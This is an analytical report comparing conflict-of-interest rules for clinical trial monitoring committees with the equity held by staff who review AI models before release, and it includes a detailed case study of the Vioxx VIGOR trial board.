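# Company equity and AI safety review, compared with conflict-of-interest rules for clinical trial monitors

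## What do trial monitoring committees and AI safety review bodies decide?

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on volunteers, usually by comparing those who receive it with those who receive a placebo or an existing therapy. The sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial and usually owns the product, often stands to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the result. In many large trials, a panel of outside experts therefore reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. This panel is called a data monitoring committee (DMC) or a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB).

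Companies that develop artificial intelligence face a similar decision. Before they release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, they have to judge whether it could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They may then release the model, delay it, restrict who can use it or withhold it. Most of the people who advise on this decision work for the developer, and many own a small part of it.

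### A data monitoring committee at work

US federal agencies began to attach such committees to some of their large trials in the early 1960s. In 1967 an advisory group to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, proposed making the arrangement formal. The group recognized that people who design and run a trial may not be fully objective about its early results, and it wanted outsiders to review them. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance for trial sponsors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, recounts this history. Companies adopted the practice later, mostly from the 1990s. FDA has since drafted a revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but in July 2026 it was still marked as a draft and not for implementation, so the 2006 guidance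 remains in effect.

Neither text is binding. FDA regulations require a monitoring committee only for emergency research conducted without patients' informed consent. For other trials, the agency recommends one when the trial compares rates of death or serious illness, and considers one unnecessary for most short studies of symptom relief. Funders can be stricter. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID, 2024), part of the NIH, requires a committee for every phase 3 trial it supports (the large, late trials on which approval usually rests) and for any randomized efficacy trial planning to enroll more than 200 people.

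The sponsor generally appoints the members of a trial monitoring committee, alone or with the steering committee that runs the trial on its behalf, and often picks the chair. A committee can have as few as three members. Most are clinicians in the relevant specialty, and at least one is a biostatistician. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist, and some committees include a person with the disease or a close relative of someone who has it. The FDA recommends leaving out doctors who are enrolling patients in the same trial, because knowing which way the results are leaning may change how they recruit. The agency is also wary of people with strong known views on the treatment, and most of all of people whose finances the outcome could substantially affect.

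These precautions matter because most large drug trials are blinded, so patients, doctors and the sponsor do not know who is taking the drug, but the committee does. FDA gives the example of a new diabetes drug. Diabetics already have more heart attacks than other people, so nobody can tell from a single heart attack in the trial whether the drug was to blame. That requires a count for each group, which usually only the committee has while the trial is running. A statistician prepares the tables, preferably one with no financial or other important connection to the sponsor. The tables may label the groups only as A and B, in case someone mislays a copy, but FDA wants the members to have the key, since they cannot weigh harm against benefit without knowing which group took the drug.

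The sponsor does not see the interim comparison between trial groups because it could then change the trial's goals or size to suit, and even an innocent change would damage the credibility of the result. Meetings are therefore divided into sessions. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment, dropouts and other figures that are not broken down by trial group. Normally, only the members and the statistician attend the closed session, where they review the comparison. NIAID adds a closed executive session for the members and a non-voting secretary, where the members decide on their recommendations.

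The committee usually recommends that the trial continue as designed. It may instead recommend a change, such as lowering the dose or excluding patients at special risk. It can also recommend pausing enrollment until a doubt is resolved, or ending the trial. The usual grounds for ending a trial are harm, clear benefit, and futility, meaning the trial is very unlikely to succeed even if completed.

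The evidence needed to stop a trial early depends on the reason for stopping. A useless drug will look effective by chance at some point if statisticians check the data often enough, so the trial's plan sets a high bar for stopping because of benefit. FDA usually considers less proof sufficient for stopping because of harm. Even when the data on benefit pass the bar, the committee can advise the sponsor to continue if a safety concern remains unresolved. The members therefore exercise a good deal of judgment, which a private stake in the outcome could influence.

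A trial monitoring committee recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. This is its role under ICH E6(R3), the international standard for running trials, according to ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, a glossary entry from a professional association of clinical researchers. The sponsor decides whether to accept the recommendation. At NIAID, the institute's leadership approves or rejects major recommendations for the trials it sponsors. It generally follows them, and must send the monitoring board an explanation when it does not. If a committee reports an excess of serious harm, FDA requires the sponsor to investigate whether it must report the finding to the agency. FDA may also ask for the committee's records once the trial is over.

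For example, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson were testing milvexian, a drug against blood clots, in patients who had recently had a heart attack or a related emergency. They planned to enroll 16,000 people, according to Fierce Biotech's *BMS and J&J's blood thinner flunks phase 3, denting big blockbuster hopes*. In November 2025, at an interim review fixed in advance, the trial's monitoring committee concluded that the trial was unlikely to meet its main goal, and the companies stopped it. Bristol Myers shares slipped 5.4% in premarket trading, according to Hart's *Bristol Myers, J&J Stop Late-Stage Trial After Heart Disease Treatment Falls Short*, so a committee member with $100,000 in those shares would have lost about $5,400 on paper. The full results supported the committee's advice, as milvexian did no better than placebo at preventing major cardiovascular events, according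 to HCPLive's *LIBREXIA ACS* (2026).

### Review before an AI model's release

AI developers design their own reviews, so the details differ, but the reviews use much the same information. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities by checking whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, whether it can find and exploit software flaws, and how far it can act without supervision. The company has usually published a safety framework that names capability thresholds at which it promises stronger safeguards.

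An internal staff group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reads the test results first. It advises the company on whether the model has reached a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards (filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, protection against theft of the model) reduce the risk enough.

The chief executive, or another officer accountable for releases, then decides the wider question of whether to release the model, when, to whom and with which restrictions. That person usually also has to consider customers, revenue and competitors' upcoming launches.

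The board of directors, or a committee of it, oversees the executive. A board committee typically decides whether management has followed the company's own framework and whether its decision should stand. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, can delay or halt a release. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect some of the board members who oversee releases, but do not judge each model themselves. Some developers have only some of these bodies.

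The staff group is most like a DMC. Both review technical evidence that the public cannot see and advise someone else, who makes the decision. But the staff group's members are colleagues of the people who built the model, and the executive who wants to launch it is not blinded to the results. There is also less outside review to catch the staff group's mistakes. A drug that succeeds in its trial still needs FDA approval before the sponsor can sell it, whereas in the United States a developer can generally release a model without a license from any agency.

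AI reviewers also have less direct evidence than DMCs. A DMC counts events that have already happened in two comparable groups of patients, while an AI reviewer has to infer from the company's internal tests what millions of people might do with a model that none of them has used yet. Given the same results, two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold, so it is harder to tell from a decision alone whether a reviewer's judgment was sound.

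### Conflict of interest

The standard account of conflicts of interest in medical ethics goes back to *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson 1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. He distinguished a primary interest, which a professional has a duty to protect, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick 2003) quotes his definition of a conflict of interest as "a set of conditions" in which professional judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". For a trial monitor, the primary interests are the welfare of the patients and the validity of the research. For someone who reviews an AI model before release, the primary interest is the safety of the people the model could harm.

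A person can have a conflict of interest under this definition without having committed misconduct. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* builds on Thompson's work. It is a chapter of a later expert committee report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, and it stresses that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences the person. Secondary interests include ambition, the wish for recognition and loyalty to friends. Most are legitimate, and some are desirable. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee did not claim that it corrupts people more than other interests do.

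People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that money would never sway them, or that others should judge their decisions instead of their finances. The National Academies committee answered both replies. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People can also be influenced without being aware of it, so sincerity does not settle the question. Most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and experts who can may only be able to do so after the damage has occurred. Besides protecting judgment, the rules are meant to give the public good reason to trust it. This matters a good deal for AI releases, where so much of the evidence stays inside the company.

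A reviewer who weighs the good a model could do for patients against the help it could give a poisoner is balancing two primary interests, which the National Academies committee called a conflict of obligation. The reviewer also has a conflict of interest if their savings depend on the launch.

### Equity and the possible remedies

At AI companies the secondary interest is usually equity, a stake whose value moves with the company's. The simplest kind is a share. A share option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. An option to buy at $10 yields $40 if the share is worth $50, and nothing if the share is worth $8. A stock unit is a promise to hand over a share, or its value in cash, at a later date. Some companies have instead granted profit rights, which pay out part of any growth in the company's value.

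Employees rarely receive all their equity at once. It vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule, commonly over four years with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. Someone who leaves after two years on that schedule keeps about half of the grant and usually forfeits the rest.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell if the company is unlisted, because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or its investors buy shares from them at a set price, generally with a limit on how many each employee may sell.

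There are several ways to deal with such a stake. Disclosure means telling others about the financial interest while keeping it. Recusal means taking no part in a decision because of an interest in its outcome. Divestment means giving up the interest, by sale or otherwise, so that it can no longer influence the decision. Outside membership means appointing people the company does not employ, though they may still have a financial interest in it.

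FDA describes independence as a continuum and says that data monitoring committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" of the trial sponsor, which generally selects the members, defines their task and pays them. But the payment is for serving on the committee and should not depend on whether the drug works, and sponsors are expected to choose members who have no stake in the product. By contrast, AI developers usually pay their safety reviewers partly in company equity.

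## What financial interests do trial rules bar, and which do they allow?

The written rules on whether trial monitors may own stock in the sponsor differ, and they are looser than the ban people often describe. Regulators would certainly prefer that monitors own none. The rules that apply depend on who runs the trial and where the sponsor wants to sell the product.

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States refers to the 2006 guidance, which FDA still listed as final on its website in September 2026. In the European Union, the main text is the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005). It took effect in January 2006, and slides by Teerenstra (2025), a statistician who worked on the agency's later advice, mention a plan to revise it. Like the FDA texts, EMA's guideline is advice, and a sponsor can take another approach that meets the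 legal requirements.

Each of the NIH's 27 institutes and centers sets the rules for the trials it funds. The rules bind members of its boards because they must sign a declaration and the institute can refuse them. NIAID has a policy for its monitors (NIAID, 2015), as does the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Monitors at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) sign its *Board Conflict of Interest & Confidentiality Statement* every year.

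The table compares the six texts. "No specific rule" means only a general test applies, such as whether the trial's outcome could substantially affect the person's finances.

| | FDA, 2006 guidance | FDA, 2024 draft | EMA, 2005 guideline | NIAID | NHLBI | NIEHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in the sponsor | Exclude "serious" conflicts, disclose the rest | No ongoing financial tie | No financial interest in the outcome | Conflict above $5,000 | Possible conflict above $5,000 | Possible conflict at any amount |
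| Consulting fees | Same test as for stock | None while serving | Same test as for stock | Conflict at any amount | Possible conflict | Generally a conflict, including the past year |
| Competitors' stock | No specific rule | No ongoing tie to direct competitors | No specific rule | Conflict above a minimum amount | Possible conflict above $5,000 if the trial would directly affect the competitor | Possible conflict at any amount |
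| Family holdings | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Count, including household members and close relatives | Count for a spouse, partner or dependent | Possible conflict, including professional associates |
| Investigators and trial leaders | Should not serve | Should not serve | Should not serve | Must be independent of the investigators | Possible conflict, even on a closely related study | Must be independent of the study |
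| Binding? | No | No, and not in effect | No | Yes, on its own boards | Yes, on its own boards | Yes, on its own boards |
| Who decides | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Division director, who may allow advice without a vote | Member steps aside, or institute grants a waiver | Excluded unless the ethics official grants a waiver |

### Stock in the sponsor

In the 2006 guidance, FDA advises the sponsor to screen candidates, exclude anyone with a serious conflict, and tell the other members about any lesser conflict that it does not think would impair the person's objectivity. A small shareholder could therefore serve if the other members were told. The sponsor decides what counts as small, although it usually has more at stake in the trial than anyone else. FDA has some means of checking, because it may ask for the committee's charter before the first interim analysis. The charter sets out the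 committee's procedures and normally covers how the sponsor assesses conflicts.

The 2024 draft is stricter. Apart from pay for committee work, FDA wants members to have "no ongoing financial relationship" with the sponsor or its direct competitors, which on a plain reading rules out even one share. But in a later passage FDA objects only to "significant" financial connections, which would allow a small holding. It also warns that too rigid a definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, since they are likely to have dealt with sponsors in their field. Even if FDA finalizes the draft unchanged, it will be hard to say whether a monitor with $1,000 in the sponsor's shares complies.

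EMA comes closest to a ban. It says candidates for the monitoring committee should have no financial interest in the trial's outcome, and it gives no minimum amount or procedure for waivers. It expects the committee's working procedures to include a declaration of members' possible conflicts. The company submits those procedures when it applies to sell the drug, so a European regulator can see, after the trial, what the members declared.

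The NIH institutes are more specific about amounts and more open about exceptions. A monitor for NIAID who has more than $5,000 in the company must declare it and certify their status again before every meeting. The director of the responsible division decides whether the interest compromises the person's judgment, or would appear to. The director may clear the person to serve in full, exclude them, or let them comment as a consultant without a vote. NHLBI tells members to recuse themselves from any matter where they have a real, perceived or potential conflict. It can also waive its requirements "where permissible" but does not explain when that is.

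NIEHS sets no minimum amount, so a single share could be a conflict. It excludes anyone with a financial conflict unless the ethics official grants a waiver. If the conflict is only apparent, the official may let the person serve after finding that this would not impair the integrity of the study. The official must put that decision in writing. NIEHS removes members who fail to disclose a conflict.

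Under four of the six texts (FDA's 2006 guidance and the three NIH policies), someone who owns the sponsor's stock can sit on the committee if the holding is small enough or the right official agrees. The common claim that the rules bar all stockholders is therefore wrong. The two stricter texts are a draft and a guideline.

The dollar thresholds are also a rough measure of what a monitor could lose. A monitor with $5,000 in Bristol Myers Squibb, the most NIAID and NHLBI would disregard, would have lost about $270 when the milvexian trial stopped. If the sponsor had been a small company with one drug, its shares might have lost most of their value, and the monitor could have lost $3,000 or $4,000.

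Options are even harder to measure. NHLBI includes them at their current value but does not say how to calculate it. Someone with options to buy 10,000 shares at $10 would gain nothing by exercising them while the shares trade at $10, but would gain $50,000 if a successful trial raised the price to $15. An institute that counted only what the holder could make today would miss most of the financial interest.

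### Fees, competitors, relatives and trial roles

The list of examples in NIAID's *Identifying Potential Conflict of Interest for Individuals Serving on Advisory Committees* is stricter about fees than about shares. It counts stock as a conflict only above $5,000, but it counts any payment from the commercial sponsor. One reason may be that a consultant knows people at the company and may want more work from them, while an ordinary shareholder is unlikely to have such a relationship.

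The policies also differ in the period they cover. NIEHS generally counts consulting work from the past year. FDA's draft covers only ongoing relationships, so a consultant whose contract ended a month earlier might qualify as a monitor. NHLBI lists negotiating for a job as a possible conflict, so its policy also covers work that has not started.

A monitor who owns stock in a competitor has the opposite incentive, since they may gain if the trial fails, and could be too quick to stop a useful drug. FDA defines a direct competitor as the sponsor of a trial for a product that competes, or would compete, with the one being tested. NHLBI's wording is broader and covers any company whose interests the trial would "directly and predictably" affect.

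Monitors can also have ties to a competitor without owning any of it. For instance, they might serve on the monitoring committee for its similar drug and so know confidential results from both trials. EMA calls this a conflict to avoid when the other trial is for the same disease. FDA's 2006 guidance asks the sponsor only to identify and disclose it.

Neither FDA nor EMA has a specific rule about a monitor's relatives. The NIH institutes all do, and NIAID's is the broadest on holdings, covering spouses, dependent children, anyone in the household and other relatives with whom the monitor is close. NIEHS's rule also covers colleagues, mentors and students who could benefit financially from the study.

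All six texts are strict about people who help run the trial, and not only for financial reasons. EMA says anyone involved in conducting the trial should stay off the committee, and that a plan to give monitors authorship of the published results is also a conflict. The NIH institutes look at earlier publications. NIAID counts any paper written with the trial's principal investigator in the past five years, on any subject, while NHLBI looks back three years. If a monitor works at the same institution as one of the investigators, NHLBI may let the monitor stay on the board and abstain from votes about that site.

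The EMA gives the sponsor's employees as the obvious example of people who should not serve as trial monitors, because they naturally have an interest in the outcome. AI company employees who review their employer's models before release would fail this test even if they owned no shares.

### Investigators' thresholds and unlisted shares

Doctors who treat patients in a trial may not sit on its monitoring committee, but they may own the sponsor's stock. Two binding federal regulations cover such holdings, and both begin by requiring disclosure.

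Under 21 CFR Part 54, a company that applies to FDA to sell a product must report certain financial interests of the investigators in the trials that support its application. These include any pay that depends on the result, as well as shares in a listed sponsor worth more than $50,000 and consulting fees and similar payments of more than $25,000, during the trial and for a year afterwards. The regulation does not forbid these interests, but FDA can respond by auditing the investigator's data, asking for another analysis or study, or declining to rely on the study.

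The other regulation, 42 CFR Part 50, covers investigators whose research is funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the NIH. Since a 2011 revision, its threshold has been $5,000, a tenth of FDA's figure for shares. The threshold applies to the combined value of an investigator's listed shares and the past year's payments. The investigator's institution, usually a university or hospital, decides whether the interest is a conflict and how to manage, reduce or remove it. NIAID's policy for monitors cites this rule for its $5,000 figure.

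An investigator with $20,000 in the sponsor's listed shares would therefore have to declare them in an NIH-funded trial, but the holding would be well below the threshold for a report to FDA. Timing may partly explain the gap. The institution reviews the interest before the researchers spend the grant, when it can still change who does what. FDA usually receives its report after the trial has ended, when it can only decide how far to trust the data.

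If the company is unlisted, neither threshold for shares applies and any equity counts, including options. Part 54 covers interests whose value cannot be readily determined from public prices. This wording suggests that the main reason for the difference is that a $50,000 limit is of little use without a public price. An estimate from the company or the investigator would not help much, because both would have a reason to keep it low.

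Unlisted equity also calls for caution for reasons the regulations do not state. An unlisted drug company may have only one product, so a single trial can multiply the value of its shares or wipe it out. Shareholders usually cannot sell in the meantime, so they cannot quickly remove the conflict. However, neither regulation makes employees report equity in their own employer. Part 54 requires the sponsor only to identify the investigators it employs, and Part 50 excludes an investigator's stake in the institution doing the research if that institution is a for-profit company. Applied to AI, the strict treatment of unlisted equity would therefore cover an outside evaluator who held shares in a developer, but not the developer's own staff.

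The NIH policies for monitors do not clearly distinguish listed from unlisted stock. NIAID and NHLBI apply the same $5,000 threshold to all stock, so someone would have to estimate the value of a stake in an unlisted company. NIEHS avoids this problem by counting any amount of stock.

### The fee for committee service

Every rule on sponsor payments has to allow the fee for sitting on the committee. FDA's draft exempts this fee but rules out other financial relationships with the sponsor. According to EMA, the sponsor pays members' expenses and often an honorarium for their time. EMA would like the committee to be completely independent of the sponsor, but regards this payment and the sponsor's role in appointing members as "unalterable relations". Neither agency sets a maximum fee in these texts.

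The main argument for allowing companies to pay trial monitors for their work is that the payment does not depend on how the drug performs. A monitor who advises stopping a trial for harm earns the same for that meeting as one who advises continuing. Reading the data tables properly also takes time, and few qualified people would do it for a company without pay.

The fee could still have some influence. If the sponsor pays by the meeting, the income ends when the trial does, which gives members a small reason to let it run. They may also hope that the company will appoint them again. Both incentives are much weaker than that of a large shareholding, since a member who isn't reappointed loses only a few days' paid work. They also favor the drug less consistently, because a sponsor may be glad to learn that its drug is failing so that it can stop spending money on the trial.

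Monitoring boards run by an NIH institute can avoid taking any money from the company. NIAID counts an honorarium from the commercial sponsor as a conflict but exempts honoraria and travel expenses paid by NIAID. The institute still has an interest in the trial because it chose to fund it, but it does not own the product.

### Safety committees with the sponsor's own staff

Some drug trial safety committees include the sponsor's employees, and these committees may be a closer match than a DMC for an AI developer's staff group.

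Company staff sit on monitoring committees most often in early trials, which test a new drug on a small number of people to find a safe dose. At that stage, most of the knowledge about the drug is held within the company. EMA's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) therefore accepts that the committee may need company staff, particularly when the trial is exploratory. But it calls for enough independent members that people heavily involved in developing the drug or running the trial do not make the decisions alone. It also says that outside members make the committee more credible.

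EMA defines a data monitoring committee (DMC) as one whose members are all independent of the sponsor, so the company must give this mixed group another name, such as safety review committee. EMA says a DMC may still be useful alongside it, for example when unexpected or critical findings could lead to a controversial decision that does not have to be made immediately.

Sponsors also have safety teams that work across all the trials of a drug. Sometimes a single case is enough for the team to notice a problem and alert the regulator. FDA gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction that doctors can often trace to a drug. With common events such as heart attacks, someone has to compare the trial groups using unblinded data. FDA's draft allows either a DMC or a separate safety team, which may be inside the company, to do this.

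FDA attaches conditions to the second arrangement. The people who see unblinded safety data should be separate from those who run the trial, and they should not see data on whether the drug works. Their task is also narrower than a DMC's, since they generally advise the sponsor on whether it has to report a suspected risk to FDA and the investigators, while a DMC can recommend ending the trial. FDA notes that reporting a risk may require less evidence than stopping a trial. The sponsor's duties have become clearer since the draft came out. In December 2025, FDA issued final guidance on sponsors' safety reporting and safety assessment, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*.

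*Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, disagreed with the rule that safety teams should not see whether the drug works, and complained that FDA had not explained it. Regeneron, a drug company, objected to applying the rule to data monitoring committees, which need to weigh harm against benefit. Regeneron's objection seems right for a group that decides whether a trial should continue. A group that decides only whether to report a harm has less need to know about the benefit, and someone who knows that the drug is working may be tempted to explain the harm away.

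Neither agency asks the staff on these committees to give up their shares. AI safety reviewers are in much the same position, since they also work for the company and may own part of it. The difference is that a company safety team in a drug trial has limits on whom it works with and what it sees, and its findings may have to go to a regulator. Large trials often have an independent DMC as well. An AI developer that copied these controls would keep the people who built the model off its safety review group and would not show the group sales forecasts or launch plans. It would still need an outside body to receive reports of serious findings.

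### How the boards work in practice

The best study of real boards in these sources is more than ten years old. *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* (2013), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, a watchdog inside the US health department, covered all 44 of the NIH's risky, multi-site phase 3 trials that ended in 2009 and 2010. The office read records of 399 closed meetings from 39 of the trials and surveyed board members and the trials' principal investigators.

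The boards did their basic job. They had seven members on average, most met once or twice a year, and 91% of their meetings ended in a recommendation. They advised stopping four trials because the treatment did not work and three because the trials could not recruit enough patients, and all seven ended.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that board members had generally submitted the required conflict-of-interest forms. It did not report how many members declared a holding, how often an institute made an exception, or what happened to the people with conflicts. It also said it had not assessed whether any recommendation was biased, so the report does not establish whether the financial rules improved the boards' advice.

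The investigators were more worried about the institutes themselves. Staff from nine of the ten institutes had attended closed sessions, where the board looks at interim results, even though the institutes were paying for the trials. Half of the 30 principal investigators who replied thought institute staff should stay out. Six of the 11 outside experts interviewed were also concerned about how much the staff took part. Others said that staff helped the board make informed decisions and did useful work such as taking notes. Only 14 of the 180 board members who replied thought their board had not stayed independent of the NIH, though members may not be the best judges of that. The NIH agreed to clarify the role of its staff, but did not accept that their presence was a conflict of interest.

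In 14 of the 39 trials, board members reviewed only masked data at every meeting, so they did not know which patients were receiving the treatment. Masking makes it harder for a member with a financial interest to favor a drug, but it also makes it much harder to notice that the drug is hurting people.

All ten institutes said they had trouble recruiting members. The work is voluntary, lasts for years and pays little. Some members called the conflict disclosures onerous and pointed out that past work with the sponsor could disqualify them.

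Drug companies made a similar complaint about FDA's 2024 draft. PhRMA, the main trade association for US drug makers, argued that there are now many more committees and a limited number of people qualified to sit on them, Hayes reports. It asked FDA for flexibility, including the option to mitigate a conflict instead of excluding the person. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug company, raised the same problem for rare diseases, which may have only a few experts.

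These companies would benefit from looser rules, but the shortage seems to be real, since the NIH institutes reported it too. The shortage is a better argument for leniency about past work than about stock, because a monitor can usually sell listed shares before joining a committee but can't undo a past collaboration. Neither the institutes nor the companies said how many candidates they had lost because of shareholdings, and it may be very few. Samsung Bioepis also suggested that disclosure could matter as much as excluding people, but it was referring to experts who already have strong views on a treatment, not those who own part of the company that makes it.

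## Does a financial stake change what a reviewer decides?

The trial rules assume that a financial stake can distort a monitor's judgment. Researchers have rarely been able to test this on trial monitoring committees, because members deliberate in private over results that nobody else sees. But lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx made one committee's decisions public in unusual detail.

### Merck's VIGOR trial

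Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck, a US drug company, developed Vioxx to treat arthritis pain without these side effects, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. By then Merck was already running a trial, VIGOR, to test whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. According to a federal judge's opinion in a lawsuit by Merck's investors (Chesler, 2015, *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*), the trial gave Vioxx to about half of its 8,076 rheumatoid arthritis patients and naproxen to the rest. The trial was blinded, but a five-member monitoring board could compare the two groups.

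The board met on November 18, 1999 to discuss "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" among the patients on Vioxx, according to *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), a post on a website for people suing Merck. NPR later reported that by the start of that month, 79 of the roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the two drugs were equally dangerous, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. But the board was watching for many kinds of harm, and some were bound to differ between the two groups by chance.

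When the board last met, in December, deaths and serious heart problems were still about twice as common on Vioxx. The board decided that the problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyze them as soon as possible.

Members later told NPR that they could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both. Their uncertainty was reasonable, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot, and VIGOR had no placebo group that could have settled the question. But Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University pointed out that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart. He and two other experts NPR consulted thought, in retrospect, that the trial should have ended early. Their comments appear in *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's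 report at length.

The final results made the naproxen explanation look weaker. Patients on Vioxx had 20 heart attacks and those on naproxen had 4, so naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference. Aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) reports that the overall risk of cardiovascular events on Vioxx was 2.37 times the risk on naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06). Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that it doubled the rate of blood clots compared with a placebo.

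### What the chair owned and was paid

Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, chaired the board. NPR reported that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the role. That is more than 14 times the $5,000 threshold at which NIAID and NHLBI now treat a monitor's stock as a conflict. Merck's policy at the time called for a board with no financial stake in the trial.

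He also signed a consulting contract with Merck two weeks before the trial ended. Merck agreed to pay him $5,000 a day for 12 days over two years, or $60,000 in all, to sit on one of its advisory boards. The monitoring board had held its last formal meeting by then, but some patients were still taking their study drugs. NHLBI would now count an advisory role like this as a possible conflict even if it were unpaid.

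The contract came shortly after a disagreement about the heart data. Merck had wanted to put off the analysis that the board requested. When Weinblatt insisted, Merck offered to analyze the heart problems reported up to a cutoff date one month before the trial ended, and he accepted. Three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx came after that date, and Merck left them out when it published the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Five years later, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a notice by the journal's editors, described inaccuracies in the article's data.

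Furberg told NPR that the contract could look like "a payback for being a loyal, supportive investigator." Weinblatt replied in writing that he had used his independent medical judgment, "uninfluenced by any other considerations or interests," and had followed the disclosure rules as best he could. He said he deeply resented any suggestion that the advisory role conflicted with his work as chair, because the monitoring board had finished its task.

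Another board member told NPR that he had not given talks for Merck while he served. He then checked his records and found that he had, for its speakers bureau in the summer of 1999. He said he owned no Merck stock. A Merck employee attended all the board's meetings, including the private sessions, and wrote the minutes. One of Merck's lawyers said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

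Another Merck lawyer, Ted Mayer, defended the board in a letter responding to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a *BMJ* article critical of Merck. He described the board's members as highly qualified and said the hint of a conflict came with "particularly ill grace" from the article's four authors, who had all consulted for lawyers suing Merck. One of them had acknowledged that he and his assistants would receive roughly $300,000. Mayer also pointed out that Merck had presented the missing heart attacks at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. He admitted that he was paid to represent Merck and did not claim to be objective.

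### Why one case cannot settle the matter

The VIGOR board's decision looks bad in hindsight, and its chair had a financial interest in the company. But nobody can rerun the trial with a chair who owned no shares, and there are several other explanations for the decision.

The board's expertise may also have affected its decisions. Mayer described a board of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, which he called a fitting line-up for a trial about the stomach. He did not mention a cardiologist. If the board had none, its members may have been readier to believe that naproxen protected the heart, or less sure how to respond to heart attacks in a trial designed to count ulcers. The presence of the sponsor's employee may also have discouraged frank discussion, even among members who had no shares.

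FDA's later decisions also suggest that a board without shares might have let the trial go on. The agency had the complete data by early 2001 and did not think it justified taking Vioxx off the market. In April 2002 it approved the drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008), which is very critical of the company, says FDA was probably right that this evidence was not enough on its own. FDA staff did not need to own Merck shares to reach a lenient judgment, though a monitoring board, unlike FDA, has a direct duty to the patients in its trial.

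The chair pressed Merck for an analysis that the company wanted to delay, which a monitor who wanted above all to protect his shares would be unlikely to do. But he accepted a compromise on the cutoff date that made the drug look safer, and then took a fee from Merck. An honest man who was slightly too accommodating could have both insisted on the analysis and given way on the date, and his financial ties to Merck might or might not have made him too accommodating.

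The amounts were significant but probably not life-changing. Merck's share price almost halved in under two months after it withdrew Vioxx in 2004, according to Prospect. A similar fall would have cost the couple about $35,000. Stopping VIGOR in December 1999 would probably have hurt the price less, because the drug had been on sale for only seven months. The consulting contract was therefore worth more than the likely loss on the shares. It is harder to show that the contract influenced the board, because it could have affected the December decision only if the chair already expected something like it.

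### The judgment of Merck's own scientists

Merck's employees had a closer tie to the company than the board did, and the investors' lawsuit shows how two of them reacted to the same data. On March 9, 2000, a group of Merck scientists first saw which patients had taken which drug. That day Edward Scolnick, who ran the company's research, emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the effect came from the way the drug worked. Alise Reicin, another senior scientist, testified that her first impression was also that Vioxx had caused the difference.

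They soon became less sure. Within days, Reicin and others were looking for research that might show naproxen protected the heart. On March 12, she circulated the only study she could find on whether any similar painkiller did so, and it was about a different drug. The next day, according to meeting minutes, Scolnick said he could not tell whether naproxen was making things better or Vioxx was making them worse. Merck later publicly favored the naproxen explanation.

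Merck's scientists could have changed their explanation because their pay and reputations depended on Vioxx, or because they were carefully checking a first impression. They reviewed heart problems in Merck's other trials, including two in which elderly patients took Vioxx or a placebo, and the company says they found no sign of added risk. The search looks biased because they settled on the explanation with weaker evidence. Their first explanation, that Vioxx harmed the heart, had a plausible mechanism, which Merck's own consultants had warned about before the drug went on sale. The one they came to prefer, that naproxen protected the heart, had little support, as an FDA reviewer quoted by Berman noted in 2001, because no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen had tested it.

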